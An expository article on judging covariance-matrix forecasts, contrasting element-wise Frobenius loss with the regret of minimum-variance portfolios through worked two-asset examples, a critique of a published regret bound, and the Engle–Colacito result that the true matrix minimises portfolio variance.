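# Evaluating covariance forecasts by the portfolios they produce

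## Covariance forecasts, their errors and the portfolios built from them

A covariance forecast predicts how much the returns on a set of assets will vary over a coming period and how closely they will move together. Fund managers use these forecasts to divide money among assets, and banks use them to estimate how much they could lose. There are two common ways to score a forecast. A statistician compares each number in it with a measurement of how the returns behaved afterwards. An investor builds a portfolio from it and records how much the portfolio's value swings. The two scores can rank the same forecasting models differently, so anyone choosing a model also has to choose a score.

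### Returns, variances and covariances

The return on an asset is its gain or loss over a period, including any dividend or interest, as a fraction of its price at the start. The variance is the expected squared deviation of the return from its mean. Its square root is the volatility, which has the same units as the return and is usually quoted per year; a fairly calm share might have an annual volatility of 20%. The covariance of two returns is the expected product of their deviations from their means, and it is positive when the two assets tend to rise and fall together. The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two volatilities, and it lies between −1 and 1.

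An investor needs all of these because the variance of a portfolio depends on all of them. With fractions w₁ and w₂ of the money in two assets, the portfolio variance is

w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + 2w₁w₂σ₁₂,

where σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances and σ₁₂ is the covariance. The last term is where diversification comes from: the lower the covariance, the more the two assets' swings cancel. With p assets there is such a term for every pair. Matrix notation shortens the whole sum to w′Σw, where w is the column of weights and Σ is the covariance matrix, a square table with the p variances down its diagonal and the covariance of assets i and j in row i, column j.

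The covariance matrix of p assets is symmetric, so it has p(p + 1)/2 separate entries. For 100 assets, there are 100 variances and 4,950 covariances, or 5,050 entries in all. Farrell (1976), in *The Multi-Index Model and Practical Portfolio Analysis*, did this count and judged the full matrix nearly useless in practice, partly because it strained the memory of the largest computers. Computers now have enough memory, but data are still limited. A year of daily returns on 100 assets gives about 25,000 observations, or about five per entry, and older returns may come from a market that has since changed.

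In *On Portfolio Optimization*, Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok (1999) drew 500 American stocks each April from 1968 to 1998 and computed their variances and correlations from the previous five years of monthly returns. The average correlation between two stocks was 0.28, but single pairs ranged from −0.38 to 0.92. Past covariances predicted later ones weakly. Across pairs, the correlation between past and later covariances was 0.34 when the later ones were measured over 36 months and only 0.18 when they were measured over 12. The 12-month result is low partly because a covariance measured over such a short period is itself noisy.

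### Scoring against a proxy or through a decision

Nobody observes the covariance matrix Σ from which returns came, even after the period is over, so a forecast of it cannot be checked directly, as a rain forecast can be checked against a rain gauge. Patton and Sheppard (2007) start from this difficulty in *Evaluating Volatility and Correlation Forecasts*. The forecaster has to be judged on the single set of returns for each day.

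One answer is to use a proxy, an observable stand-in for Σ. The simplest is the outer product of the day's returns, a table of each return multiplied by itself and by every other return. If one share rises 1% and another falls 2%, the outer product gives their covariance for the day as 0.01 × (−0.02) = −0.0002, even if the two shares usually move together. Any correlation computed from a single day's outer product is exactly 1 or −1. The proxy is still useful because it is unbiased (its errors average out to zero), as long as mean returns are close enough to zero to ignore. Johansson, Ogut and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple Method for Predicting Covariance Matrices of Financial Returns*, consider that a safe assumption for most daily, weekly and monthly returns. A realized covariance, which adds up products of returns over short intervals within the day, is a much less noisy proxy. In Patton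 and Sheppard's simulations, which used single-asset variances, even 30-minute returns made tests of forecasts considerably more powerful.

Direct evaluation compares the forecast, H, with a proxy using a loss function. A common choice is the squared Frobenius loss, the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two matrices; another is QLIKE, which comes from the Gaussian likelihood. Indirect evaluation uses H to make a decision, such as choosing a hedge, an option price, a limit on trading losses or a portfolio, and scores the outcome. Most such decisions need further assumptions. An option price depends on a pricing model, and a loss limit depends on the shape of the return distribution, so a bad result may come from one of these assumptions rather than from H. Patton and Sheppard identify hedging and mean-variance portfolio choice as exceptions, because the correct covariance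 matrix improves the result without strong assumptions of that kind.

### The minimum-variance portfolio

In the portfolio theory that Harry Markowitz founded in the 1950s, an investor minimises the portfolio's variance, w′Σw, subject to a budget constraint (the weights sum to one) and a target expected return. Without the target, the solution is the minimum-variance portfolio, which has the lowest variance of any fully invested portfolio.

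The weights follow in a few lines. Write 1 for a column of ones, so that the budget constraint is w′1 = 1. The Lagrangian is w′Σw − 2λ(w′1 − 1), and its derivative with respect to w is zero when

Σw = λ1.

Entry i of Σw is the covariance of asset i with the portfolio as a whole. At the minimum, then, every asset has the same covariance with the portfolio. If one had a lower covariance than another, moving a little money into it would reduce the variance. Multiplying both sides by the inverse matrix gives w = λΣ⁻¹1, and these weights sum to one only if λ = 1/(1′Σ⁻¹1). Therefore

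w = Σ⁻¹1 / (1′Σ⁻¹1),

and the variance of the portfolio is λ itself. An investor who has only a forecast puts H where the formula has Σ.

Take two assets with volatilities of 20% and 30% and a correlation of 0.3. The variances are 0.04 and 0.09, and the covariance is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.018. For two assets the formula reduces to

w₁ = (σ₂² − σ₁₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁₂) = 0.072 / 0.094,

or about 76.6%, which leaves 23.4% for the riskier asset. The portfolio variance is 0.0349 and the volatility 18.7%, lower than that of either asset alone. Nothing in the formula keeps the weights positive. With a correlation above two thirds, the weight on the riskier asset would turn negative, and the investor would have to sell it short, that is, borrow it and sell it.

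If the forecaster gets both volatilities right but puts the correlation at 0.6, twice its true value, the weights become 93.1% and 6.9%. Under the true matrix, that portfolio has a volatility of 19.3%, less than one percentage point above that of the portfolio built from the true matrix. The increase is small despite the very large error in the correlation because the variance changes slowly near its minimum. The difference in variance between the two portfolios, here 0.0026, is called regret.

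With hundreds of assets, the errors can raise a portfolio's risk far more. Chan and colleagues imagined an investor who picks a minimum-variance portfolio from 250 American stocks every year from 1973 to 1997, without short sales and with at most 2% in any stock. Equal weights gave an annual volatility of 16.62%, and weights based on past variances and covariances reduced it to 12.94%. Perfect foresight of the following year's variances and covariances would have reduced it to 6.85%. Historical estimates thus achieved a little under two fifths of the possible reduction. Even the true Σ would not have achieved all of it, because perfect foresight here covers the chance variation in each year's returns as well as their underlying covariances.

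Researchers settled on this portfolio as the usual test mainly because its formula contains no expected returns, which are very hard to estimate. After 25 years of data on an asset with 20% volatility, the standard error of its mean annual return is 20%/√25, or four percentage points, nearly as large as the 5% premium over the riskless rate that Chan and colleagues assume for stocks. Sampling returns more often makes the estimate of variance more precise but does not improve the estimate of the mean. Portfolio weights also react strongly to small changes in expected returns. A test that also relied on forecasts of expected returns could easily reward a covariance forecast for a lucky guess about the means.

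### The main forecasting models

The simplest forecaster is the rolling sample matrix, the average of the outer products over the last M days. It weights those days equally and ignores earlier ones. If M is smaller than the number of assets, the matrix is singular, so it has no inverse and the weight formula can't be used. Exponential smoothing replaces the cut-off with weights that decline as returns age. Johansson and colleagues report that the suggested setting in RiskMetrics, a widely used risk system, multiplies a return's weight by 0.94 for each day that passes, which halves it in about 11 days.

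Factor models reduce the number of values to estimate. The single-index model assumes that each stock responds to the market with its own sensitivity, called its beta, and that the rest of its return is independent of the other stocks. The covariance of stocks i and j is then βᵢβⱼ times the variance of the market. For 100 stocks, the model needs 100 betas, 100 residual variances and one market variance, which is 201 numbers instead of the 5,050 distinct entries in the full covariance matrix. Other models add factors such as industry or company size. Shrinkage either takes a weighted average of the noisy sample matrix and a more stable target, such as the single-index matrix, or makes the sample matrix's extreme eigenvalues less extreme.

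Dynamic conditional correlation (DCC), a model that the econometrician Robert Engle proposed in 2002, estimates volatilities and correlations separately. Each asset first gets its own GARCH model, in which the variance depends on the size of recent returns and on its own previous value. Dividing each return by its predicted volatility leaves standardised returns, z, whose correlations the model updates by

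Qₜ = (1 − a − b)Q̄ + a zₜ₋₁z′ₜ₋₁ + bQₜ₋₁,

before rescaling Q to have ones on its diagonal. Here Q̄ is the long-run correlation matrix. Just two parameters, a and b, govern the movement of every correlation, and there are many of those: 1,225 for 50 assets, as Engle and Kelly (2008), in *Dynamic Equicorrelation*, point out. Realized-covariance models start from better raw material. They compute a realized covariance matrix for each day from returns within the day, then forecast the next matrix from the sequence of past ones.

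### From Elton and Gruber to Engle and Colacito

The comparison of such models began when computers could handle only small sets of stocks. Elton and Gruber (1973), in *Estimating the dependence structure of share prices, implications for portfolio selection*, found that a very crude method forecast best. It assigns the average of all past correlations to every pair of stocks. This method beat single-index and multi-index models, and beat the full set of historical correlations by a wide margin. Metcalfe (2007), in *An Empirical Investigation of Sector Correlation Forecasting Techniques*, explains that averaging removes random noise, whereas extra factors can add more noise than explanatory power. However, averaging also discards real differences between pairs. According to Engle and Kelly, the equal-correlation assumption improved portfolios as well as forecasts, producing better allocations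 than a wide range of alternatives.

Elton, Gruber and Urich (1978), in *Are Betas best?*, again favoured the constant correlation. Eun and Resnick (1988), in *Estimating the Dependence Structure of Share Prices*, confirmed the result on American data but found that the full historical correlations forecast better in Japan. Metcalfe also found the full historical matrix among the best performers when forecasting correlations between sub-sectors of the stock market. That makes sense if a sub-sector index has already averaged away much of the noise in its individual companies.

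Studies in the 1990s used longer samples, more stocks and factor models with up to ten factors. Chan and colleagues scored their forecasts both by statistical error and by the volatility of optimised portfolios. Complicated models did no better than simple ones at lowering portfolio volatility, and three factors were enough to choose a minimum-variance portfolio. In the literature review of *Improved Estimates of Correlation Coefficients And Their Impact on the Optimum Portfolios*, Elton, Gruber and Spitzer report that the constant correlation still had the smallest errors in Chan and colleagues' comparison of correlation forecasts, and that the portfolio test ranked the methods in the same order. The two rankings also matched in their own experiments. They forecast correlations a year ahead, from 1968 to 2001, and beat the constant correlation by grouping firms by industry or by characteristics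 such as size.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Elton, Gruber and Spitzer adjusted every forecast to have the same average correlation and combined each one with the same historical variances. The forecasts could therefore differ only in how they spread correlation among pairs of assets. Forecasts that also differ in their volatilities or average correlation have many more ways to do well on one score and badly on the other.

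Until the 2000s, it was also unclear what a portfolio comparison measured when the portfolio had to reach a required return, because the result might depend on the expected returns the researcher assumed. Engle and Colacito (2006) removed much of this uncertainty by showing that, when true expected returns are constant, the correct covariance matrix gives the lowest expected variance whatever non-zero expected returns the researcher assumes. Patton and Sheppard concluded that a researcher can therefore attribute a lower portfolio variance to the covariance forecast. Since then, portfolio comparisons have not always matched statistical scores. In 2023, Johansson and colleagues found that their own smoothing method did better than DCC on a likelihood-based score, but that the two performed about equally well in portfolios.

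## Why the forecast closest to the true matrix can give the worse portfolio

Johansson and colleagues had to score their forecasts against noisy returns, and noise alone could make two scores disagree. But even if the true covariance matrix Σ were known, the forecast closest to it could still produce the worse portfolio, because distance between matrices and portfolio variance give weight to different errors.

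### What Frobenius loss counts

In symbols, the squared Frobenius loss of a forecast H is

‖H − Σ‖² = the sum, over all i and j, of (hᵢⱼ − σᵢⱼ)².

The Frobenius loss, the square root of the sum of squared errors, has the units of a variance. Laurent, Rombouts and Violante (2009), in *On Loss Functions and Ranking Forecasting Performances of Multivariate Volatility Models*, treat it as the matrix version of the mean squared error. They note that it counts each covariance error twice, since the covariance of assets i and j appears in row i, column j and in row j, column i. With 100 assets, the sum has 10,000 terms, and 9,900 of them come from covariances.

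Every entry has equal weight in the sum, but the entries differ greatly in size. If one share has a volatility of 20% and another has 60%, their variances are 0.04 and 0.36. A forecaster who overstates both variances by 10% makes errors of 0.004 and 0.036, and after squaring, the more volatile share contributes 81 times as much to the loss. The contribution of a given percentage error in a variance grows with the fourth power of volatility. A minimum-variance investor has nearly the opposite priorities and, if the two shares were uncorrelated, would hold nine times as much of the less volatile one.

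Correlation makes the mismatch worse. The eigenvectors of a covariance matrix of p assets are p uncorrelated combinations of those assets, and the eigenvalues are the variances of these combinations. Inverting the matrix keeps the combinations and replaces each variance λ with 1/λ. Since the minimum-variance weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹1, they respond most to the combinations with the lowest variance, which are typically long in some assets and short in similar ones. Suppose a forecast understates one eigenvalue by 0.005. The multiplier 1/λ rises by about 5% if the true eigenvalue is 0.10 but doubles if it is 0.01, even though the Frobenius loss is the same in both cases.

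### Two forecasts of one matrix

Let asset 1 have a volatility of 20% and asset 2 a volatility of 25%, with a correlation of 0.8. The true variances are then 0.04 and 0.0625, and the covariance is 0.04. The formula for two assets gives

w₁ = (0.0625 − 0.04) / (0.04 + 0.0625 − 2 × 0.04) = 0.0225 / 0.0225 = 1,

so the best portfolio holds only asset 1 and has a variance of 0.04. Asset 2 has the same covariance with this portfolio as asset 1 does, so neither buying it nor selling it short would help.

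Forecast A multiplies the whole true matrix by 1.5. Forecast B has both variances right and overstates only the covariance, at 0.048 instead of 0.04.

| | True matrix | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of asset 1 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Variance of asset 2 | 0.0625 | 0.09375 | 0.0625 |
| Covariance | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.048 |
| Frobenius loss | 0 | 0.047 | 0.011 |
| Minimum-variance weights | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2.23, −1.23) |
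| Forecast variance of that portfolio | 0.040 | 0.060 | 0.030 |
| True variance of that portfolio | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.074 |

B has two errors of 0.008, so its Frobenius loss is √(2 × 0.008²) = 0.011. A has errors of 0.02 in three entries and 0.03125 in the fourth, so its loss is 0.047, about four times as large. Yet A gives exactly the right portfolio, because it is the true matrix multiplied by a constant, which does not change the weights that minimise the variance. An investor who uses B would short asset 2 for 123% of the portfolio's value and put the proceeds into asset 1. The resulting portfolio has a true volatility of 27.2%, which is higher than the 20% of the best portfolio and higher even than the volatility of the riskier asset alone.

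A modest error in one number does this much damage because of its effect on the spread between the two assets, that is, one unit of asset 1 held against one unit of asset 2 sold short. The true variance of the spread is 0.04 + 0.0625 − 0.08 = 0.0225. Under B it is only 0.0065. The spread's covariance with asset 1 is truly zero, but under B it is −0.008, so the spread looks like a hedge. An investor who starts with asset 1 and adds t units of the spread has the forecast variance

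0.04 − 2 × 0.008t + 0.0065t²,

which is lowest at t = 0.008/0.0065 = 1.23. Overstating the covariance by 20% has thus created a hedge that does not exist and hidden 71% of the risk of holding it.

### An exact formula for regret

Fonseca (2026), in *The Decision Geometry of Covariance Estimation for the Global Minimum-Variance Portfolio*, expresses regret exactly in terms of the error in the weights. Let w be the best weights, ŵ the weights built from H, and δ = ŵ − w the difference. Expanding the true variance of the investor's portfolio gives

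ŵ′Σŵ = w′Σw + 2δ′Σw + δ′Σδ.

At the minimum every asset has the same covariance with the portfolio, so Σw = V1, where V is the minimum variance. The middle term is therefore 2Vδ′1. Both sets of weights sum to one, so the entries of δ sum to zero and the middle term vanishes. What remains is

regret = (ŵ − w)′Σ(ŵ − w).

For forecast B, δ is 1.23 units of the spread. The formula gives 1.23² × 0.0225 = 0.034, which is the difference between 0.074 and 0.040 in the table.

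The right-hand side is the variance of the difference between the two portfolios' returns, which investors call squared tracking error. Researchers had used it for this purpose before. *The Dispersion Bias* (2017) finds that the squared tracking error of minimum-variance portfolios built from a principal-components covariance matrix does not approach zero as the number of assets grows. In the same limit, the variance the matrix predicts for the portfolio becomes negligible relative to the true variance. Forecast B has a mild form of this fault, since it predicts a variance of 0.030 when the true variance is 0.074.

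Regret is quadratic in δ, so an error in the weights one tenth as large produces one hundredth of the regret. The formula holds only if the investor can sell short. Otherwise, the middle term 2δ′Σw may be positive, and regret is at least δ′Σδ. A ban on short sales can also keep δ small. Under such a ban, an investor using forecast B would hold only asset 1, and regret would be zero.

### Errors that do no harm

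Write E = H − Σ for the error in the forecast. Entry i of the vector Ew is the error in the covariance between asset i and the best portfolio. Suppose that this error is the same number, c, for every asset, so that Ew = c1. Then

Hw = Σw + Ew = (V + c)1.

This is the condition for minimum variance under H, so the true best weights w also minimize the forecast variance. They are the only weights that do so as long as H is positive definite. The investor therefore chooses the right portfolio, however large the entries of E, and is wrong only about its variance, by c. Forecast A is an example, since its error is half the true matrix and Ew = 0.02 × 1.

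Errors other than those of scale can also be harmless. In the example w is (1, 0), so Ew is the first column of E, which does not include the error in asset 2's variance. A forecast C might be correct except that it puts that variance at 0.25, a volatility of 50% instead of 25%. Its Frobenius loss is then 0.188, more than 16 times that of B, but its weights are (0.25 − 0.04)/(0.29 − 0.08) = 1 on asset 1 and zero on asset 2, so its regret is again zero.

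For p assets, requiring all entries of Ew to be equal imposes p − 1 conditions on the p(p + 1)/2 distinct entries of the error, or 99 conditions on 5,050 numbers when there are 100 assets. Fonseca concludes from this that the portfolio decision ignores most of the covariance error. That is correct as a count of dimensions but helps little in practice, because nothing makes an ordinary sampling error satisfy even one of the 99 conditions, and an investor who doesn't know w cannot tell which errors would. Fonseca also accepts that the portfolio does not become accurate while the matrix stays wrong in the directions that affect the portfolio, so the benefit is a smaller constant, not a faster rate of learning.

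### How far the weights move

For small errors, Fonseca differentiates the weight formula and obtains

ŵ − w ≈ −(I − w1′)Σ⁻¹Ew,

where I is the identity matrix. The product Σ⁻¹Ew is the raw response of the weights to the error. The factor in brackets subtracts a multiple of w so that the new weights still sum to one.

For forecast B, Ew is (0, 0.008) and Σ⁻¹Ew is (−0.36, 0.36). These entries already sum to zero, so the predicted changes in the weights are +0.36 and −0.36. The actual changes are +1.23 and −1.23. Because regret depends on the square of the change, the approximate regret is 0.0028, while the actual regret is 0.034, twelve times as much.

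The approximation is off for B because it divides the mistaken covariance of 0.008 by the true variance of the spread, 0.0225, whereas the investor's optimiser divides it by the forecast variance, 0.0065. Fonseca reports that the approximation is off by about 2% when the error is 2% of the size of Σ, with size measured by the largest absolute eigenvalue. B's error is still under 9% by this measure, but the relevant comparison is with the spread's low variance, and only there is the error large.

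An exact version takes one more line of algebra. Multiplying Hw = V1 + Ew by H⁻¹ and using the fact that both sets of weights sum to one gives

ŵ − w = −(I − ŵ1′)H⁻¹Ew.

The error now affects regret through both Ew and the inverse of the forecast. Fonseca's proposition that regret depends on the error only through Ew is therefore true for small errors but false in general. For example, forecast D has the same overstated covariance as B, 0.048, and also overstates the variance of asset 2, at 0.0785 instead of 0.0625. Ew is the same as for B, but D's two errors cancel in the forecast variance of the spread, which is back at its true value of 0.0225, and the weights are (1.36, −0.36). D has a larger Frobenius loss than B, 0.020 compared with 0.011, but its regret is more than 90% lower.

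Forecast D also casts doubt on Fonseca's suggestion that a forecaster with limited data should concentrate on the covariances among assets that the portfolio holds. The best portfolio here holds none of asset 2, so a forecaster following this advice would neglect it. But the forecast variance of asset 2 determines whether the loss from the covariance error is 0.003 or 0.034. Assets that the best portfolio leaves out can still do harm if the optimiser wrongly treats them as hedges.

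### A bound with the wrong units

Fonseca also offers a general upper limit on regret:

regret ≤ C₀ ‖w‖² ‖E‖² cond(Σ).

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of squared weights, ‖E‖ is the largest eigenvalue of the error in absolute value, and cond(Σ) is the largest eigenvalue of Σ divided by the smallest. Fonseca claims that C₀ is an absolute constant and that C₀ = 1 is enough.

Changing the units of return shows that this cannot be right. If the researcher writes a return as 5 (per cent) instead of 0.05, every variance becomes 10,000 times as large, and so does regret. But ‖E‖² becomes 100 million times as large, while the weights and the condition number stay the same. The two sides of the inequality scale differently, so no single C₀ can work for every choice of units. For forecast B, with returns as fractions, the right-hand side without C₀ is 1 × 0.008² × 9.57, or about 0.0006, and regret is 0.034,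 so C₀ would have to be at least 56. With returns in per cent, a C₀ of 0.0056 would be enough.

The error comes at the end of the proof, where Fonseca absorbs an additional factor, the largest eigenvalue of Σ⁻¹, into the constant even though it has the units of one over a variance. The supporting simulations gave ratios below 1, but that result depends on the scale of the simulated matrices. Restoring the factor would fix the units, but the proof also assumes that the actual change in the weights stays close to the first-order change, and forecast B violates that assumption.

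A limit that does hold uses the smallest eigenvalue of the forecast. Subtracting Hw = V1 + Ew from the optimiser's own condition and multiplying by δ′ gives δ′Hδ = −δ′Ew. The left side is at least λ_min(H)‖δ‖². On the right, only the deviations of Ew from its average entry matter, because δ sums to zero. Calling those deviations d,

regret ≤ λ_max(Σ) ‖d‖² / λ_min(H)².

For forecast B this gives 0.78, about 23 times the actual regret, so it is useless as an estimate. It does identify the danger, though, and a forecaster can compute part of it, the smallest eigenvalue of H, in advance. If that eigenvalue is very low, an ordinary error can produce an extreme portfolio. Shrinkage methods that raise the lowest eigenvalues of a sample matrix guard against this.

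### Common and relative errors in stock volatilities

Real forecasts contain different mixtures of harmless and harmful errors. Ammon and Heinz (2026), in *Exploiting Common Volatility Dynamics in High-Dimensional Portfolio Selection*, separated these errors for the volatilities of stocks in the S&P 500 index. Each month from January 1990 to February 2025, they forecast the volatilities of about 445 stocks in several ways, combined most of these forecasts with the same correlation forecast, and formed minimum-variance portfolios. Any difference between two portfolios that share a correlation forecast comes from their volatility forecasts.

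They measured each stock's error as the logarithm of its forecast variance over its realized variance, so forecasting double the realized variance counts as much as forecasting half of it. The logarithm also stops volatile stocks from dominating the measure, which they do under Frobenius loss. The mean squared error splits exactly into two parts. The common part is the square of the month's average error across stocks, and the relative part is the mean squared deviation of the individual errors from that average. A forecast that overstates every variance by 50% has only the common part and, like forecast A, gives the right weights.

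| Volatility model | Total error | Common part | Relative part | Portfolio volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic factor model | 0.495 | 0.157 | 0.338 | 9.87% |
| ARMA, coefficients shared within industries | 0.495 | 0.161 | 0.335 | 9.27% |
| ARMA, coefficients shared by all stocks | 0.496 | 0.161 | 0.335 | 9.13% |
| ARMA, separate coefficients for each stock | 0.502 | 0.160 | 0.342 | 9.78% |
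| Static factor model with lagged factors | 0.502 | 0.149 | 0.354 | 10.55% |

ARMA models predict a stock's volatility from its own past values and past forecast errors, while the factor models explain many volatilities by a few common influences. The static factor model in the last row has the same total error as the separate ARMA models, but the volatilities of their portfolios differ by 0.77 percentage points. The factor model predicts the overall level of volatility more accurately, which doesn't help this investor, but it predicts the differences between stocks less accurately.

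The split does not fully explain the portfolio results. The dynamic factor model and the best ARMA model have almost the same relative error, 0.338 and 0.335, but their portfolios are 0.74 points apart. The separate ARMA models have a larger relative error than the dynamic factor model, yet their portfolio is slightly less volatile. The relative part treats errors in all stocks alike, whereas regret depends on which stocks have the errors and how those stocks correlate with the others. Ammon and Heinz sensibly call the pattern only a plausible explanation.

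### The case for Frobenius loss

Frobenius loss is zero for the true matrix and positive for every other matrix. Laurent and colleagues require any well-defined loss function to have a unique minimum at the true matrix, and they show that Frobenius loss also ranks forecasts the same way, on average, when an unbiased proxy replaces Σ. Portfolio variance doesn't meet this requirement, because forecasts A and C tie with the true matrix. A researcher who selected models by portfolio variance alone could choose a matrix that overstates every variance by half.

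Frobenius loss also limits the error in the forecast variance of every portfolio. For a portfolio with weights x, that error is at most ‖x‖² times the loss, and ‖x‖² is never above 1 for a fully invested portfolio without short positions. A low loss therefore guarantees a decent risk estimate for every such portfolio. In the example, the error in the variance of a portfolio without short positions is at most 0.004 under forecast B and at least 0.02 under forecast A. A bank that wants to know the risk of holdings its clients have already chosen should strongly prefer B. The guarantee is weaker when an optimiser chooses the weights from the forecast. The portfolio optimised using B has a ‖x‖² of 6.5, and the optimisation favours positions whose risk B understates.

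In *Forecasting High-Dimensional Covariance Matrices of Asset Returns with Hybrid GARCH-LSTMs*, Boulet (2021) reports that Engle and Colacito regarded losses that compare matrices element by element as unsuitable for covariance forecasts, and accordingly faults two earlier studies of neural networks for scoring their models this way. The objection seems too strong as a general rule, because such a loss suits the bank well, but it is a fair warning for someone choosing a forecaster to build minimum-variance portfolios.

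Both criteria give the true matrix their best score, so they can conflict only over imperfect forecasts, which are the only kind researchers have in practice. Even then, the criteria can agree under certain conditions. In *Nonlinear Shrinkage of the Covariance Matrix for Portfolio Selection*, Ledoit and Wolf (2017) considered estimators that keep the eigenvectors of the sample matrix and change only its eigenvalues, and looked for the eigenvalues that minimise the true variance of an optimised portfolio. In large samples, the formula for these eigenvalues is the same one that minimises Frobenius loss. They had expected the formula that minimises Frobenius loss for the inverse matrix, since portfolio weights depend on the inverse.

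In hindsight, the result makes some intuitive sense. Once the eigenvectors are fixed, each defines a portfolio, and the Frobenius-optimal eigenvalue is that portfolio's true variance. An investor dividing money among these portfolios needs the same variances to weigh each one's reward against its risk. The best eigenvalues for estimating the inverse matrix are different. In tests on historical returns for 100 stocks, the minimum-variance portfolio built from estimates of these true variances had a volatility of 10.99%, against 13.11% for the plain sample matrix.

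A stock market only partly meets the theorem's assumptions. The number of assets and the number of observations must both be large, and the covariance matrix must not change. The vector of expected returns must also point in a random direction relative to the estimated matrix. In a minimum-variance problem, the vector of ones replaces the vector of expected returns, and its direction is not random in this sense. Stocks tend to rise and fall together, so the combination with the highest variance is usually close to equal holdings of all of them.

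*Non-linear shrinkage of the price return covariance matrix is far from optimal* (Bongiorno and Challet, 2021) examines what happens when the covariance matrix changes over time. Bongiorno and Challet drew 10,000 portfolios of 50 large American stocks from 1995 to 2017. For each, they kept the eigenvectors from a past window and used the next window's returns to find two sets of eigenvalues, one minimising Frobenius loss and the other minimising the portfolio's realized variance. The second set always gave lower average volatility. The gap became small only when both windows were very long and the researchers had shuffled the days between them, so that past and future had the same expected covariances.

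Part of that gap is unavoidable, because eigenvalues chosen with hindsight to minimise realized variance cannot do worse on it than others, and they are fitted to chance features of the later window that no forecaster could have known. The shuffling adds a reason for the rest. When covariances drift, the eigenvectors go out of date, and the eigenvalues that bring the matrix closest to the true one no longer give the portfolio with the lowest variance. Bongiorno and Challet knew of no way to estimate the portfolio-optimal eigenvalues from past data alone, although Kim, Tae and Lee (2025), in *Estimating Covariance for Global Minimum Variance Portfolio*, have since trained a covariance estimator directly on the portfolio decision.

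## Why the correct covariance matrix gives the lowest portfolio variance

A score that ignores many of the errors in a covariance matrix can still be a fair way to choose a forecaster, provided no matrix scores better than the true one. Portfolio variance meets that condition. The proof for the minimum-variance portfolio takes a few lines, and *Testing and Valuing Dynamic Correlations for Asset Allocation* (Engle and Colacito, 2006) extends the result to portfolios that must reach a required return.

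### Fully invested portfolios

Let w be the minimum-variance weights under the true matrix Σ. Patton and Sheppard write any other fully invested portfolio as w + c, where the entries of c sum to zero. By the same algebra as for regret, the cross term 2c′Σw vanishes, and

(w + c)′Σ(w + c) = 1/(1′Σ⁻¹1) + c′Σc.

The last term is the variance of the positions c, so it can't be negative. If Σ is positive definite, meaning that no combination of the assets is free of risk, the term is zero only when c is zero. Patton and Sheppard state a strict inequality for every incorrect forecast, which is slightly too strong because an incorrect forecast can still produce the right weights.

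All the forecasters choose from the same set of portfolios, and a forecaster who knows the true matrix Σ chooses the one with the lowest true variance. The same reasoning applies when short sales are banned or each holding is capped, provided every forecaster faces the same limits. It fails when the limits depend on the forecast. For example, if each forecaster scales their holdings to a forecast volatility of 10%, one whose forecast overstates risk will hold less and record a lower variance than one who knows Σ.

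### Portfolios with a required return

Let μ be the vector of expected returns that the researcher assumes, in excess of the riskless rate, and let μ₀ be the required excess return. The investor minimises w′Hw subject to w′μ = μ₀. The weights need not sum to one, because the investor lends or borrows the difference at the riskless rate. The Lagrangian condition is Hw = λμ, and the constraint fixes λ, so

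w = μ₀H⁻¹μ / (μ′H⁻¹μ).

The true variance of this portfolio is

v(H) = μ₀² μ′H⁻¹ΣH⁻¹μ / (μ′H⁻¹μ)²,

and if H is the true matrix, it reduces to v(Σ) = μ₀² / (μ′Σ⁻¹μ).

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that v(Σ) is never the larger of the two. For any vectors a and b, the inequality gives (a′b)² ≤ (a′a)(b′b). Take a = Σ^½H⁻¹μ and b = Σ^−½μ, where Σ^½ is the symmetric matrix whose square is Σ. Then a′b = μ′H⁻¹μ, and

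(μ′H⁻¹μ)² ≤ (μ′H⁻¹ΣH⁻¹μ)(μ′Σ⁻¹μ).

Dividing by (μ′H⁻¹μ)² and μ′Σ⁻¹μ, and multiplying by μ₀², gives v(Σ) ≤ v(H). The variances are equal only if H⁻¹μ is a multiple of Σ⁻¹μ, in which case both matrices give the same weights.

This proof doesn't use the true expected returns. The vector μ has to be non-zero and the same for every forecaster, but it can be completely wrong. If all its entries are equal, the portfolio is the minimum-variance portfolio, scaled to reach the required return.

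Forecasts B and C from the earlier example illustrate the result. B overstates only the covariance, and C overstates only the variance of asset 2. The required excess return is 5%. The last two columns show the true volatility of each investor's portfolio as a percentage of the lowest possible volatility.

| Assumed excess returns on assets 1 and 2 | Volatility with the true matrix | Forecast B | Forecast C |
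|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 0% | 12.0% | 103.5 | 141.4 |
| 6%, 4% | 15.2% | 124.0 | 107.3 |
| 5%, 5% | 20.0% | 136.1 | 100.0 |
| 4%, 5% | 23.7% | 100.0 | 104.2 |
| 4%, 6% | 20.8% | 132.1 | 115.0 |

No entry is below 100, whichever expected returns the researcher assumes. But the effect of a given error varies a great deal with those returns, and sometimes there is none. Forecast B does as well as the true matrix when the assumed returns are 4% and 5%, because these are proportional to the true volatilities, 20% and 25%. When two assets offer the same return per unit of risk, the correlation does not affect how the investor divides money between them, so an error in it does no harm.

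For any wrong covariance forecast for p assets, at least p directions of μ, the eigenvectors of ΣH⁻¹, produce a tie of this kind. A test that assumes a single μ can therefore miss a serious error. Engle and Colacito's strategy, quoted in the blog post *Multivariate Volatility Forecast Evaluation*, is to prefer matrices with the lowest portfolio variance "for all relevant expected returns".

### The older objection about return forecasts

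Before this result, a researcher who compared optimised portfolios could not be sure whether a poor portfolio was due to the covariance forecast or the return forecast. A good covariance forecast may still produce a poor portfolio if it is combined with a poor return forecast.

Researchers tried to get around the problem by using returns realized afterwards. *Replicating and extending "Testing and Valuing Dynamic Correlations for Asset Allocation"* (Rigter, 2018), a bachelor's thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam, traces this approach to Elton and Gruber's 1973 study, followed by Cumby and colleagues in 1994 and Fleming and colleagues in 2001. This approach uses the average returns over the period as the expected returns for every covariance forecast. But even over a long period, a realized average is a poor measure of what investors could have expected. The researchers had replaced one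 wrong vector of expected returns with another, without proof that using a wrong vector was harmless.

Another Erasmus bachelor's thesis, Heeringa's (2018) *Assessing The Economic Value of Dynamic Conditional Correlations in a Multi-Asset Framework*, objects that using minimum-variance portfolios instead amounts to the unattractive assumption that all assets have the same expected return. The theorem largely answers this objection, because the true matrix still gives the lowest variance under that assumption, even if the assumption describes the market badly.

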